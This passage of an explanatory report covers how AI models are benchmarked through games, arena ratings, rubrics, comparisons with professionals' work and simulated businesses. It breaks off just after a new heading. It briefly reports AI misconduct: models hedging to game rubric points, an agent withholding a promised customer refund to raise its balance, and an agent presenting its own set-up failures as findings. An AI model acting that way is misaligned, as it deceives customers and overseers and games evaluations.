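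The original game is almost a decade old, so models have learned a lot about it in training. To check whether this explains their results, Epoch added the sequel, released in March 2026. Astra's 35% on the sequel suggests that its skill isn't just remembered advice, though it doesn't mean that Astra plays the sequel better, since the sequel's hardest setting is easier. But the sequel keeps much of the original, so knowledge of the first game may still help a good deal. In *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2*, a hobbyist describes giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 the complete state of the game as text soon after the sequel's release. They lost all four games with a new character and never understood its main mechanic, although every turn's text included a description of it. Opus did noticeably better with a character from the first game. Comparing new and returning characters would therefore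 be a better check on prior knowledge than comparing the two games.

The same experiment shows what makes notes useful. Both models could write in a file that carried over between games. Opus recorded enemies' attack patterns and damage, which a later player could use. Sonnet wrote remarks about situations that would never recur, such as "I used this on turn 3. Perfect decision". It also mentioned items it was carrying, which Opus then mistook for its own. Neither model wrote down open questions to test later. The experiment covered only a few games with models that are now old, but testers can check any model's notes for the same faults.

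Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticSTS*, tried to measure which kinds of memory help. Their harness never shows the model a transcript of its earlier decisions. For each decision it assembles a new prompt from separate layers: instructions, the current state with the legal actions, the relevant game rules, summaries of past games, and short strategy guides that apply to the situation. The researchers can then remove one layer and leave the rest alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro played the sequel at its easiest setting, ten times in each condition:

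| What the model had | Wins out of 10 | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced prompt, no memory | 3 | 70.4 |
| Full prompt, no memory | 4 | 69.6 |
| Guides written by people | 6 | 85.5 |
| Guides made by filling in templates | 6 | 83.3 |
| Guides written by people, and summaries of past games | 6 | 82.1 |

(A win scores 100. A loss scores the floor reached plus about 17 points for each boss defeated.)

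Cheng and colleagues calculate a p-value of about 0.37 for the increase from 3 wins to 6, so a difference that large would be common even if the guides did nothing. Reliably detecting a true rise from 30% to 60% would take about 40 games per condition. The smaller increase from 4 wins to 6 is a fairer test of the guides, because both conditions used the same full prompt.

Even with more games, this experiment would provide little evidence about whether Gemini improves with practice. People wrote the guides used in the best-scoring condition, so a gain from them would show that Gemini can follow good advice. Summaries of past games are closer to what a player learns from experience, and adding them produced no extra wins. In a separate series, the agent moved up a difficulty level after each win and retried the same level after each loss. It reached levels 6 to 8 when it could update its memory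 between games and levels 2 to 4 when it couldn't. That looks more like learning, but an agent can also climb higher by playing more games, since a lucky win moves it up and losses don't move it down.

Cheng and colleagues then gave the guides and summaries developed with Gemini to two other models, which each played five games with them. Qwen 3.6 27B's average score rose from 14.6 to 26.9, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 41.3 to 33.8. Neither model won a game with or without the notes. Five games are too few to show that the notes harmed DeepSeek, since the 95% interval for its average score with them runs from 21.7 to 45.9. But notes that help one model may not help another, so a test of whether a model learns should have it use its own notes.

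## Rating models that play against each other

Every model that plays *Slay the Spire* at the same difficulty faces the same game, so testers can compare win rates directly. In chess or poker, the difficulty depends on the opponent. A model that wins 80% of its chess games may be strong or may have met weak players, so testers need a rating that accounts for how strong its opponents were.

### From wins to a rating

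Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for human chess players, do this with one formula. If a player's rating is *d* points higher than its opponent's, its expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. For a lead of 100 points, 10^(−100/400) is about 0.56, so E is 1/1.56, or 64%. A lead of 400 points predicts 91%. Only differences matter, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would leave every prediction unchanged.

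Testers use the formula in reverse to estimate a rating lead from a score. Suppose model A wins 64 of 100 games against model B and loses 36. The standard error of that 64% is √(0.64 × 0.36 / 100), or 4.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 54.6% to 73.4%. Converting both ends into rating points gives a lead of roughly 30 to 175. With the same win rate over 400 games, the interval would still run from about 65 to 137.

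Chess federations update a player's rating as results come in:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

K sets how far one game can move a rating. Suppose two models both start at 1000 and K is 32. If A wins the first game and loses the second, it ends on 998.5. If it loses first and then wins, it ends on 1001.5, because the later game counts for more. That makes sense for people, who improve or decline, but a released model stays the same from game to game, so the order of its results only adds noise. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the game-by-game updates with a single statistical fit to all the results. Game Arena's chess ratings also come from a single fit, using the Bradley–Terry model.

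### The 2025 chess exhibition and the leaderboard

Kaggle Game Arena opened in August 2025 with a knockout chess exhibition between eight models: o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4, Grok 4, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. Each match had up to four games, and the first model to reach 2.5 points advanced (Take Take Take, *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*). o3 won and Grok 4 came second (Chessdom, *AI models chess rating list published*).

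A knockout is a poor way to rank models. Suppose one model is 100 points stronger than each opponent it meets. If we ignore draws and settle a 2–2 match with one more game, it wins a match about 75% of the time and three in a row about 42% of the time, so the best model would fail to win the event more often than not. A model that loses in the first round has met only one opponent, so its final position depends heavily on the pairings. *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* reports that the organisers seeded the models using preliminary test matches, which helps a little.

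The rankings were always meant to come from a separate leaderboard, in which every model plays every other. Google promised more than a hundred matches between each pair. Kaggle later said "40+ matches per pairing", as quoted by Chessdom, and Game Arena's technical report of September 2026 gives 40. If one model scores 64% over 40 games, the 95% interval for its rating lead runs from slightly below zero to about 230 points, so 40 games are often too few to tell which of two models is stronger. The ratings are also fitted to both models' games against all the others, which narrows the uncertainty.

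Chessdom also lists estimated ratings on a human scale, 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok 4, and notes that the main championship for chess programs requires a rating of about 3000. Game Arena estimates such ratings by having the models play the chess engine Stockfish at several skill levels. The estimates are less reliable for models outside the range of those levels.

### Poker and Werewolf

Game Arena added poker and Werewolf in February 2026. In all three games, models play from text alone, with their companies' default settings and without tools, retrieval or extra training.

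| | Chess | Poker | Werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | Two | Two | Eight, in two teams |
| Amount of play | 40 games per pair, 20 with each colour | 20,000 hands per pair | 31,472 games in total |
| Illegal or unreadable moves | Three retries, then the model loses the game | One retry, then the model checks or folds | A limited number of retries, then the model forfeits its turn |
| Rating | Elo-style | Big blinds won per 100 hands | Equilibrium rating |

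The chess harness doesn't list the legal moves, and after an illegal move it doesn't say what was wrong.

Luck matters so much in a single hand of poker that testers need a great many hands. GPT-5.2 won an average of 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand). After 180,000 hands, the 95% interval for that win rate still ran from 40 to 54, which implies that results typically swing by about 150 big blinds from one stretch of 100 hands to the next. An earlier contest, PokerBattle, had about 3,800 hands per model. With swings of the same size, its intervals would extend about 48 big blinds either side of the average, and even a win rate like GPT-5.2's would be hard to tell from breaking even.

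Game Arena also uses mirrored deals. The models play each sequence of 100 hands twice, swapping seats and cards the second time. If model A wins 30 big blinds with a pair of aces and model B wins only 20 with the same aces, the difference of 10 reflects their play more than the deal. Some luck remains, because the betting goes differently the second time.

In the poker test, unlike in a casino game, both models see each other's cards after every hand so that they can adapt to their opponent faster. The prompt, which professional players helped write, tells the model to aim for the highest expected winnings and to start from theoretically sound play. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a model would play if it chose its own approach.

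In Werewolf, two werewolves know each other and secretly kill a player each night. The other six players try to identify them, and by day everyone debates and votes on whom to exile. Among the six, the Seer can check one player's role each night and the Doctor can protect one player. Individual credit is hard to assign because players win or lose as a team. For example, a villager who dies on the first night, before saying anything, still wins if the village wins.

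Some roles are also easier to win with than others. When Gemini 3 Pro played all eight parts in 500 games under the standard rules, the village won 73.4% of them. The Seer could announce its role at once and the Doctor could then protect it every night, and the werewolves could do little to counter this. The organisers made rule changes, such as banning the Doctor from protecting the same player two nights running, which lowered the village's win rate to 56.7%.

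To allow for the roles, Game Arena calculates each model's win rate in each role. It then solves an imaginary contest in which one player picks the role that best separates two models, while two others each pick a model, aiming to come out ahead. A model's rating is its average result against the mix of opponents and roles in the solution, with zero as break-even. This method made little difference to the ranking, since Elo and two methods from voting theory put the eight models in the same order. The results by role are more informative, because they show that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast lowered their team's chances when they played the Seer, perhaps because they couldn't share what they knew without drawing suspicion.

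### The standings

The September report gives these standings for models available in February 2026. Newer models have since overtaken those models. A dash means the report gives no rating.

| Model | Chess | Poker | Werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | −15 | +0.10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | +6 | −0.36% |
| o3 | 1009 | +30 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +47 | −1.12% |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27 | −5.28% |
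| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 | −19 | −5.23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −95 | −6.78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +18 | −1.31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +13 | −3.67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | −10 | – |

The chess ratings of the two Gemini models have intervals about 200 points wide, so the 28-point gap between them is too small to show which is stronger. Both are rated far above the other models, and their lead doesn't depend on one familiar opening. When the models chose their own openings, they kept playing the Sicilian Defence, so Game Arena ran a second set of games from 20 different openings, and the ranking stayed nearly the same.

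The ranking changes a lot from game to game. The rank correlation is only 0.16 for the ten models with ratings in both chess and poker, and 0.62 for the eight with ratings in both chess and Werewolf. These figures are rough because they cover so few models, but you couldn't tell from the chess ratings that Claude Opus 4.5 made money at poker and Gemini 3 Pro lost it.

### Google's part in the platform

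Google owns Kaggle, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, built Game Arena's tournament system and helped design the scoring. The idea came from a discussion that included Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Game Arena is therefore not an independent evaluation of Gemini, although Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, calls it "an independent, public benchmarking platform" in a post that also reports Gemini models in the top two places at chess and Werewolf.

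The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reported that the two Gemini models led every ranking. Kelly hadn't claimed this for poker, where the full leaderboard was due two days after the post. In the September poker standings, the two models came sixth and eighth out of ten.

The poker result is some evidence that nobody arranged the scores in Gemini's favour. But an organiser can help its own model unintentionally through its choice of games or wording of prompts. For instance, the organisers tested the Werewolf rules only with Gemini 3 Pro, so the rules are balanced for the way that model plays. Testing with another model in all eight roles might have led to different changes.

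Game Arena publishes its code, prompts, rating scripts and complete game records. An outsider can recalculate the ratings, look for legal moves that the harness wrongly rejected, or run new games with a different prompt. These checks largely address concerns about how Google scored the games, but they can't show whether Gemini was trained more on chess than its rivals, or whether Google considered other games and dropped them. Rerunning all the games would also be expensive, and it becomes impossible once companies withdraw the old models.

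### Opponents that stay the same

Ratings from a pool of models also shift when the pool changes. Game Arena sets its lowest-rated chess model, DeepSeek V3.2, to zero. If DeepSeek V3.2 were removed, Claude Haiku 4.5 would be set to zero instead, and every remaining rating would drop by about 122 even though no model had played differently.

*BotzoneBench* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by rating models against fixed game programs from Botzone, an online platform that hosts more than 213,000 of them. For each of eight games, including chess, mahjong and Texas Hold'em, the researchers built a ladder of opponents. Level 0 plays random legal moves, and the programs at each higher level typically beat the level below in 70% to 90% of games. A model moves up when it wins at least half of its decisive games against a level. It plays 32 games against each program in the board games and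 64 in the card games, and every model gets the same shuffles.

A new model has to play only the programs on the ladder, whereas in an arena it has to play every other model. Its level also means the same thing for as long as those programs stay available. Levels aren't comparable between games, though, because some ladders are longer or have wider gaps between levels.

The results disagree with Game Arena's, where GPT-5.2 did better than Gemini 3 Pro at poker and worse at chess. In this test, Gemini 3 Pro reached the top of the ladder at poker, while GPT-5.2 just missed level 2. At chess, GPT-5.2 was the only one of five leading models to get past level 1, and Gemini 3 Pro won none of its decisive games.

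Several differences could explain this. In poker, Li and colleagues count who has more chips after 20 hands, while Game Arena counts how many chips a model wins. Gemini played cautiously in both tests. That may work well against Botzone's programs but badly against models that raise constantly, which can take a small amount from it every time it folds. Botzone also has few strong public poker programs, so even the top level of its ladder isn't very strong. In chess, the BotzoneBench harness lists the legal moves, and the ladder has wide gaps between levels. Nobody seems to have tested which of these differences matters most. Scores against fixed opponents are stable, but they measure performance only against those opponents.

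A tester can also have fixed programs play each other. In *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026), ten models each had five one-hour attempts to write a program that plays *StarCraft*. The 50 programs played one another, three simple demonstration programs and nine strong programs written by people. On the scoring scale, 0 is the level of the weakest demonstration program and 100 is that of the best human-written one. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were practically tied for first place in September 2026. McPheeters reports the average score of each model's five programs, so one lucky attempt doesn't decide the ranking. However, the models could practise against the same 12 programs that set the scale, so a high score may partly reflect tuning against them.

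### Losing and failing to finish

Elo counts a loss the same way whether the opponent played better or the model ran out of time or kept giving illegal moves. In *ChessArena* (2025), 31.1% of decisive games ended because a model couldn't produce a legal move, and 25.2% ended in checkmate.

Training can raise a model's rating mostly by stopping it from forfeiting games. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that forfeited 121 of 160 games at a simple board game. After training on single moves, it forfeited none of 154, and its rating rose from 1287 to 1525. Much of that 238-point rise probably came from no longer forfeiting, though the trained model also played well, drawing all 16 of its games against one lightweight commercial model.

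*A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* separates a model's reliability, meaning its ability to avoid ending a match early through a timeout or repeated invalid moves, from its proficiency, meaning how well it does in matches that reach a proper end. One part of the statistical model estimates the chance of an early ending, and the other estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss if the match is completed. The matches come from TextArena, an online collection of text games for models and people, whose own leaderboard uses the TrueSkill rating system, according to *TextArena* (2025).

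Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A finishes 60% of its games and wins 80% of those, while model B finishes 95% and wins half of those. Both win about 48% of all their games. The obvious way to improve A's results is to add a harness that checks moves before submitting them. The harness would do little for B, which needs to play better.

The data cover 57 models, 30 games and about 38,000 matches. Each game has 1,596 possible pairs of models, so this averages less than one match per pair per game, which is too few to rate every model separately in every game. The framework therefore describes each model by a small number of skills and each game by how much it depends on them, so results in one game help predict results in another. It can rank the models, show which ones have similar strengths, and predict scores on mathematics problems.

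Still, the two kinds of failure are hard to separate completely. In Game Arena's chess games, weak models make most of their illegal moves in the second half of the game. Often the model is in check and proposes a move that leaves its king under attack. A model that makes illegal moves in difficult positions finishes mainly its easier games, so its win rate in finished games will overstate how well it plays.

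### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Elo treats strength as a single quantity. Suppose that A beats B in 70% of games, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%, as in a noisy version of rock, paper, scissors. All three get the same rating, so the formula predicts an even game between any two of them, even though one wins 70% of the time.

The choice of entrants can then decide the winner. If nine copies of B join the pool, A and C each play most of their games against B. A usually wins those games and scores 66% overall, while C usually loses them and scores 34%. A now has a much higher rating than C, although C still wins 70% of the games between them. This could happen in practice, because companies often enter several closely related models, and *TextArena* encourages people to submit variants under separate names. *Reevaluating Openended Evaluation of Large Language Models* describes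 the method behind Game Arena's Werewolf ratings, which is designed so that adding copies doesn't change the ratings. The paper also uses a simulation to show that developers who aim for a high Elo rating may end up with models that specialise in a few skills at the expense of others.

Apparent cycles can also be noise. Game Arena's researchers found none in the full set of 31,472 Werewolf games, but random samples of 1,000 games contained about two cycles on average. A cycle among three models in a small tournament is therefore weak evidence that each model's playing style really beats the next one's.

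Because close ranks are uncertain, it often makes more sense to report tiers of similar models than an exact order. Shadarevian and colleagues put their models into three tiers after more than 40,000 matches at 50 generated card games. They later found that 32 of the rulebooks left out a detail. When they checked the effect on the rankings, some models changed places within their tier, but none moved to another tier.

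Even a reliable rating may not show how a model earned it. Grok 4 came third in Game Arena's poker standings but beat only three of its nine opponents in more than half of their matches. It placed third because of large wins against a few opponents, and it won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini lost far more chips than any other model, yet won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro. These head-to-head results appear only in the grid for each pair of models, so testers should publish it with the ratings.

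## Grading open-ended work

The rules of chess decide who won. No rule decides whether a ring design, a floor plan or a research plan is good enough, since many different versions could be acceptable. Testers use five main methods to grade such work:

| Method | What it captures | Main cost | How it tends to err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check of the final state | Whether particular results are there | Writing a check for every task | Misses faults its author didn't foresee, and rejects unexpected good work |
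| Rubric | How much of the job the model did | Experts' time to write and mark it | Gives points to work that is useless as a whole |
| Comparison with a professional's product | Whether a client would accept the work | Paying the professional and the judges | Judges disagree, and near misses count for nothing |
| Money earned in a simulation | Decisions that build on one another | Very long runs | Mixes many skills, and rewards any trick that pays |
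| Length of task completed half the time | How far a model's ability extends | Timing skilled people on each task | Assumes that longer tasks are harder |

### Automatic checks and *Agents' Last Exam*

AutomationBench, whose tasks also appear in the Artificial Analysis index, gives an agent a simulated company's customer records, inboxes and calendars. According to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, a program then compares the final state of those systems with fixed criteria, and no language model acts as a judge. Once somebody has written the check, grading costs almost nothing, and the same final state always gets the same grade. But if an agent moves the meeting it was asked to move and deletes another by mistake, a check that covers only the first meeting will still pass it.

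In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) apply automatic checks to professional work. They asked experts in 55 fields to submit completed projects, which had taken days or weeks. The agent gets a description, the input files and a virtual computer with the software a professional would use, but not the expert's result. A program then scores the agent's work from 0 to 1.

Most tasks have a condition the work must meet to earn any points. If the task is to program a milling machine, the grading program first checks that the cutting tool never collides with anything, then measures how closely the finished surface matches the design. One collision means a score of zero, even if the rest of the work is excellent. A minority of tasks, such as those that produce video clips, need a language model as judge, which answers narrow yes-or-no questions instead of giving an overall mark.

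The benchmark reports a pass rate, which is the share of tasks with full credit, and a mean score, which includes partial credit. Published totals for GPT-5.5 range from about 19% to 43%, partly because some are pass rates and some are mean scores:

| Total for GPT-5.5 | Measure | Harness | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42.8% | Mean score | Codex | Public set |
| 26.2% | Pass rate | Codex | Probably an earlier public set |
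| 24.0% | Pass rate | Codex | Public set |
| 23.8% | Pass rate | Codex | Only those that Claude Fable 5's safeguards left alone |
| 23.3% | Pass rate | Codex | The 105 that run on Linux |
| 19.1% to 23.0% | Pass rate | Four other harnesses | Public set |

Most of the pass rates come from Sun and colleagues. The mean score comes from The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*, and the 23.8% comes from *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, which compares the two models on the tasks Fable 5 answered itself. The 26.2% in Clauday's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) doesn't match the other figures. It probably predates a change in the tasks, because BestHub's *Why the Human Turing Test Is No Longer Enough* lists difficulty tiers of 59, 55 and 36 tasks, but Sun and colleagues now list 67, 55 and 38. The best single figure to quote is the 24.0% pass rate in Codex.

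Partial credit can also change which system looks better. A harness called ALE-Claw had a higher mean score than Codex in all three tiers when both used GPT-5.5, but it passed slightly fewer tasks overall.

Confusing the mean score with the pass rate can also make progress look faster than it was. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 59.3% for the new model on this benchmark. That figure matches Astra's mean score on the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, which lists its pass rate as 34.2%. Comparing 59.3% with GPT-5.5's pass rate of 24.0% would suggest that performance had more than doubled, but the pass rate rose by only about ten percentage points.

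Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* reports results on a revised set of 122 tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a pass rate of 45.9%, followed by Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 with 43.4% each and GPT-6 Astra with 42.6%. Gemini passed only four more tasks than Astra. Astra's pass rate is eight percentage points higher than on the earlier set, probably because the tasks changed.

Even with automatic marking, the test isn't cheap to run. Sun and colleagues report that one attempt at a task costs $3 to $10 on average, and Opus 5.5's run on the earlier set cost an estimated $1,340.

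### Rubrics and Epoch AI's own work

A rubric lists what good work should contain or do, and a grader marks each item separately. It suits tasks with many acceptable outcomes because two very different reports can satisfy the same list.

Epoch AI reports that in October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks of the kind its own staff do, in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get, and made one attempt at each task without human help.

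In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that graders held AI models' work to the standards they use for employees. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye still count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every product from these two models if an employee had submitted it.

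Scoring 65% on the rubric doesn't mean doing 65% of the job, as one of Astra's mistakes shows. It had to run a pilot experiment on other models, and it set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A rubric might still give such a report points for a clear question, a tidy chart and a sensible structure, even though its main conclusion is wrong. Fable 5.1 had trouble with a different kind of judgement. It had many examples of Epoch's graphic style, but produced a chart with too much information.

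Hong and colleagues also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing it makes sense for finding out what models still can't do, but it lowers the average score. If the chart task had stayed as a twelfth task with full marks, an average of 65% would have become 68%.

Epoch published another round of tests in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two in the title, which led the Epoch Capabilities Index. These are small tests at one employer, and Epoch both chose the tasks and set the standard, so they provide little evidence of how models would do in an accounts department. But they are good evidence that a model can lead the index without being ready to take over the work of Epoch's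 employees.

Models can also earn rubric points without doing the work better. Mercor (2026), the company behind the APEX-Agents benchmark, found in July that models were raising their scores by hedging, which it calls "scattergunning". The tasks come from investment banking, consulting and law, and Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* notes that about 90% of them require a text answer. If the rubric gives a point for advising against a purchase, a model that argues both for and against buying might get the point, even though the client still doesn't know what to do. Mercor changed the benchmark so that noncommittal answers no longer earn credit. Fable 5.1 stayed in first place with 68.6%, but the order below it changed.

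Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* describes a legal test in which three judges mark each document criterion by criterion, but the model gets no credit if the document contains a material hallucination, meaning an important invented claim. This rule is closer to how a client would treat the work, since a contract that cites an invented clause is useless.

### Comparison with a professional's product

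A tester can pay a professional to do the same job as the model and ask judges whether the model's version is as good, instead of listing what good work contains. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI built one such test, GDPval. Its tasks cover 44 occupations and come from people with an average of 14 years' experience. The comparison should be blind, because judges who know which version is the model's may be harsher or more lenient with it. In practice, judges can often recognize the model's version by its style.

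The Remote Labor Index compares AI agents' work with that of paid freelancers on 240 real projects. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a marquise-cut stone (a pointed oval) in place of the emerald-cut one. The freelancer delivered a 3D model and realistic pictures in rose and yellow gold, and judges compared each agent's files with those. The automation rate is the share of projects on which judges consider the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's, with no partial credit. Claude Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, but its crude prongs would still have disappointed a client.

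Jones (2025) reports in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* that the index used 40 judges. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, a commercial product called Manus, had a rate of 2.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 0.8%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 2026 rates of 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

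The best result has risen since 2025 from 6 of the 240 projects to 38, or 15.8%. The 95% interval for that rate runs from about 11% to 20%, so the improvement is much too large to be luck. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 differ by only five projects, which could easily be chance.

The models account for only part of the improvement. For the 2026 runs, the Center for AI Safety used stronger harnesses and gave each project up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and, where needed, a powerful graphics processor. It also added a critic agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. The spending limit was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, because its tokens cost more. The Center doesn't appear to have rerun the older models in the new set-up, so nobody can say how much of the rise from 2.5% is due to the set-up.

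Low rates are also sensitive to judges' mistakes. If the original panel had wrongly accepted one in fifty inadequate products, Manus would have had about eleven accepted projects instead of six.

To save money, the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an agent that opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the model's work. The Center adjusted its threshold until it accepted about as much work from four earlier systems as people had, which was 3.3%. It then tried the judge on newer models:

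| Model | Human judges | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But it accepted about 43 of GPT-5.5's products, while people accepted 15, so at least 28 of those acceptances were wrong. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, which it submitted. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and had no surface textures. A judge has to open the 3D file and look around inside it to notice this, and current agents are weak at operating 3D software. An automated judge may therefore miss the same faults that the agent missed in its own work.

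### Money in a simulated business

*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) points out that tests of finished products, however long the task, end when the model reaches its goal, so they can't show how it deals with the consequences of a bad decision three months later. A simulated business can show this, and its final bank balance provides a score without a judge.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, released the best-known example, Vending-Bench, in February 2025. The agent starts with $500 and a vending machine, and pays a fee of $2 a day. A typical cycle goes like this:

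1. The agent looks up products and orders some by email from simulated suppliers.
2. It waits several days for the delivery.
3. It sends a helper agent to stock the machine, set the prices and collect the cash.
4. It ends the day, and the simulation works out how much customers bought, given the prices, the season and the weather.

A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, but stops early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's cash plus the value of its unsold stock.

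Each of these steps is easy, but early models couldn't keep them up. Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. Its worst run ended with $476, less than it had started with. In one run, the agent assumed that an order had arrived because the delivery date had come, and sent its helper to stock goods that weren't there yet. It decided that the business had failed and announced its closure, which the simulation doesn't allow. When the simulation kept charging the $2 fee, the agent reported the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime. Andon Labs found no clear link between such breakdowns and when the model's history filled up, so running out of memory doesn't seem to explain them.

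A second version, from November 2025, simulates a full year and includes suppliers who overcharge or cheat. Gemini 3 Pro had an average balance of about $5,500 at its launch, and Claude Opus 4.6 had about $8,000 in February 2026. Both models are now old, and their balances aren't comparable with those from the first version, which had different rules and a different length.

An agent's balance is easy to measure but hard to interpret. A low balance doesn't show whether the agent chose the wrong drinks, negotiated poorly or forgot an order. Bad conduct can also raise the balance. Opus 4.6, for example, ended up with slightly more money because it promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send it. To judge whether a model could run a real shop, a tester also has to read its emails.

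### The length of task a model completes half the time

To estimate time horizons, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has skilled people do a set of tasks, most of them in software, and records how long they take. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, *H* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the model has a 50% chance of success. If β is 0.6, a model with a horizon of 8 hours should complete about 86% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 32-hour tasks. It should succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 1.6 hours, but fail about half of 8-hour tasks. These hours measure how long a person would take, and the model may finish in minutes.

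The estimates become very uncertain for strong models. In February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. The model succeeded on most of METR's tasks, so few were left to show the task length at which its success rate dropped to half. Current models are stronger, so the problem gets worse unless the tasks get longer too.

Longer tasks are expensive because timing each one means paying a skilled person for days of work. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and revised its estimates of how long people need for 26 of the existing ones. Because a model's horizon is measured in those times, such revisions can change it even when the model stays the same.

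The method also assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. This holds reasonably well for software, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index doesn't fall as the freelancer's time rises. For example, a trained musician can transcribe a piece of music quickly, but the task is still too hard for the models, which can produce in minutes some digital art that takes a person hours. A time horizon measured on software therefore shouldn't be read as the length of office job a model can handle.

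### People or programs as graders

Human grading is slow and costs far more than running a script, and two experts may disagree about the same floor plan. The Center for AI Safety cites OpenAI's finding that GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts only about five percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other. The gap is small partly because the experts disagree among themselves, so it is not clear evidence that the grader is almost as good as a person.

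The case for human grading is that a test limited to what a program can check leaves out much of the work. Sun and colleagues reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" as a task because there is no target to check the result against. They suggest having the agent reproduce an existing game, so that a program can compare its maps and characters with the original's. Reproducing a game may take just as much labour, but the agent no longer has to decide what would make a good one. In Epoch's test, models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement, so leaving out the second group would probably overstate the models' ability.

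Training may widen this gap, because developers can train a model on any task that a program can mark. Sun and colleagues observe that progress tends to speed up once a field has a widely used test with checkable answers. Scores on such tests could then rise faster than the quality of the parts of the job that a program can't mark.

Checkable work can still be hard. In mid-2026, no system passed more than one of the 38 tasks in the hardest tier of *Agents' Last Exam*. The choice of fields also matters. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to choosing fields from official lists of occupations, the method used in *Agents' Last Exam*. They prefer areas such as chip design and trading, where they expect the strongest models to have the most impact. The average score across those fields could rise quickly while most office work stayed the same.

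The case for human grading seems stronger when the claim is that a model can replace paid work. On the Remote Labor Index, the automated judge's errors were larger than the differences between the models it was judging. Automatic grading is often good enough for comparing one model with the next, and its consistency is an advantage. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* argues for more subjective grading of real tasks because existing benchmarks all seem to be running into the same bottlenecks.

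A tester can also combine human and automated grading by having people review only the work that an automated judge accepts. For GPT-5.5, that would have meant reviewing about 43 projects instead of 240. This works only if the judge rarely rejects good work, so people should also check a random sample of the rejections. Grading fewer projects also reduces the work, but it makes models harder to compare. With 60 projects instead of 240, a difference like the one between Fable 5's 15.8% and Opus 4.8's 8.3% would be hard to tell from chance.

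## Reading the logs before trusting the result

A model can earn a good score by working out how to play a game, by remembering a guide to it, or by luck. To find out which, the tester has to read the log, which records what the model saw, wrote and did on each turn. The tester should first count the runs, then check whether the model used knowledge the game hadn't yet given it, look for shortcuts, and sort the failures by cause before deciding which conclusions the score supports.

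Claude Fable 5's run through *Pokémon FireRed* is a good case to practise on. Anthropic published very little about it, but an outsider repeated the opening and published the complete log.

### How many runs?

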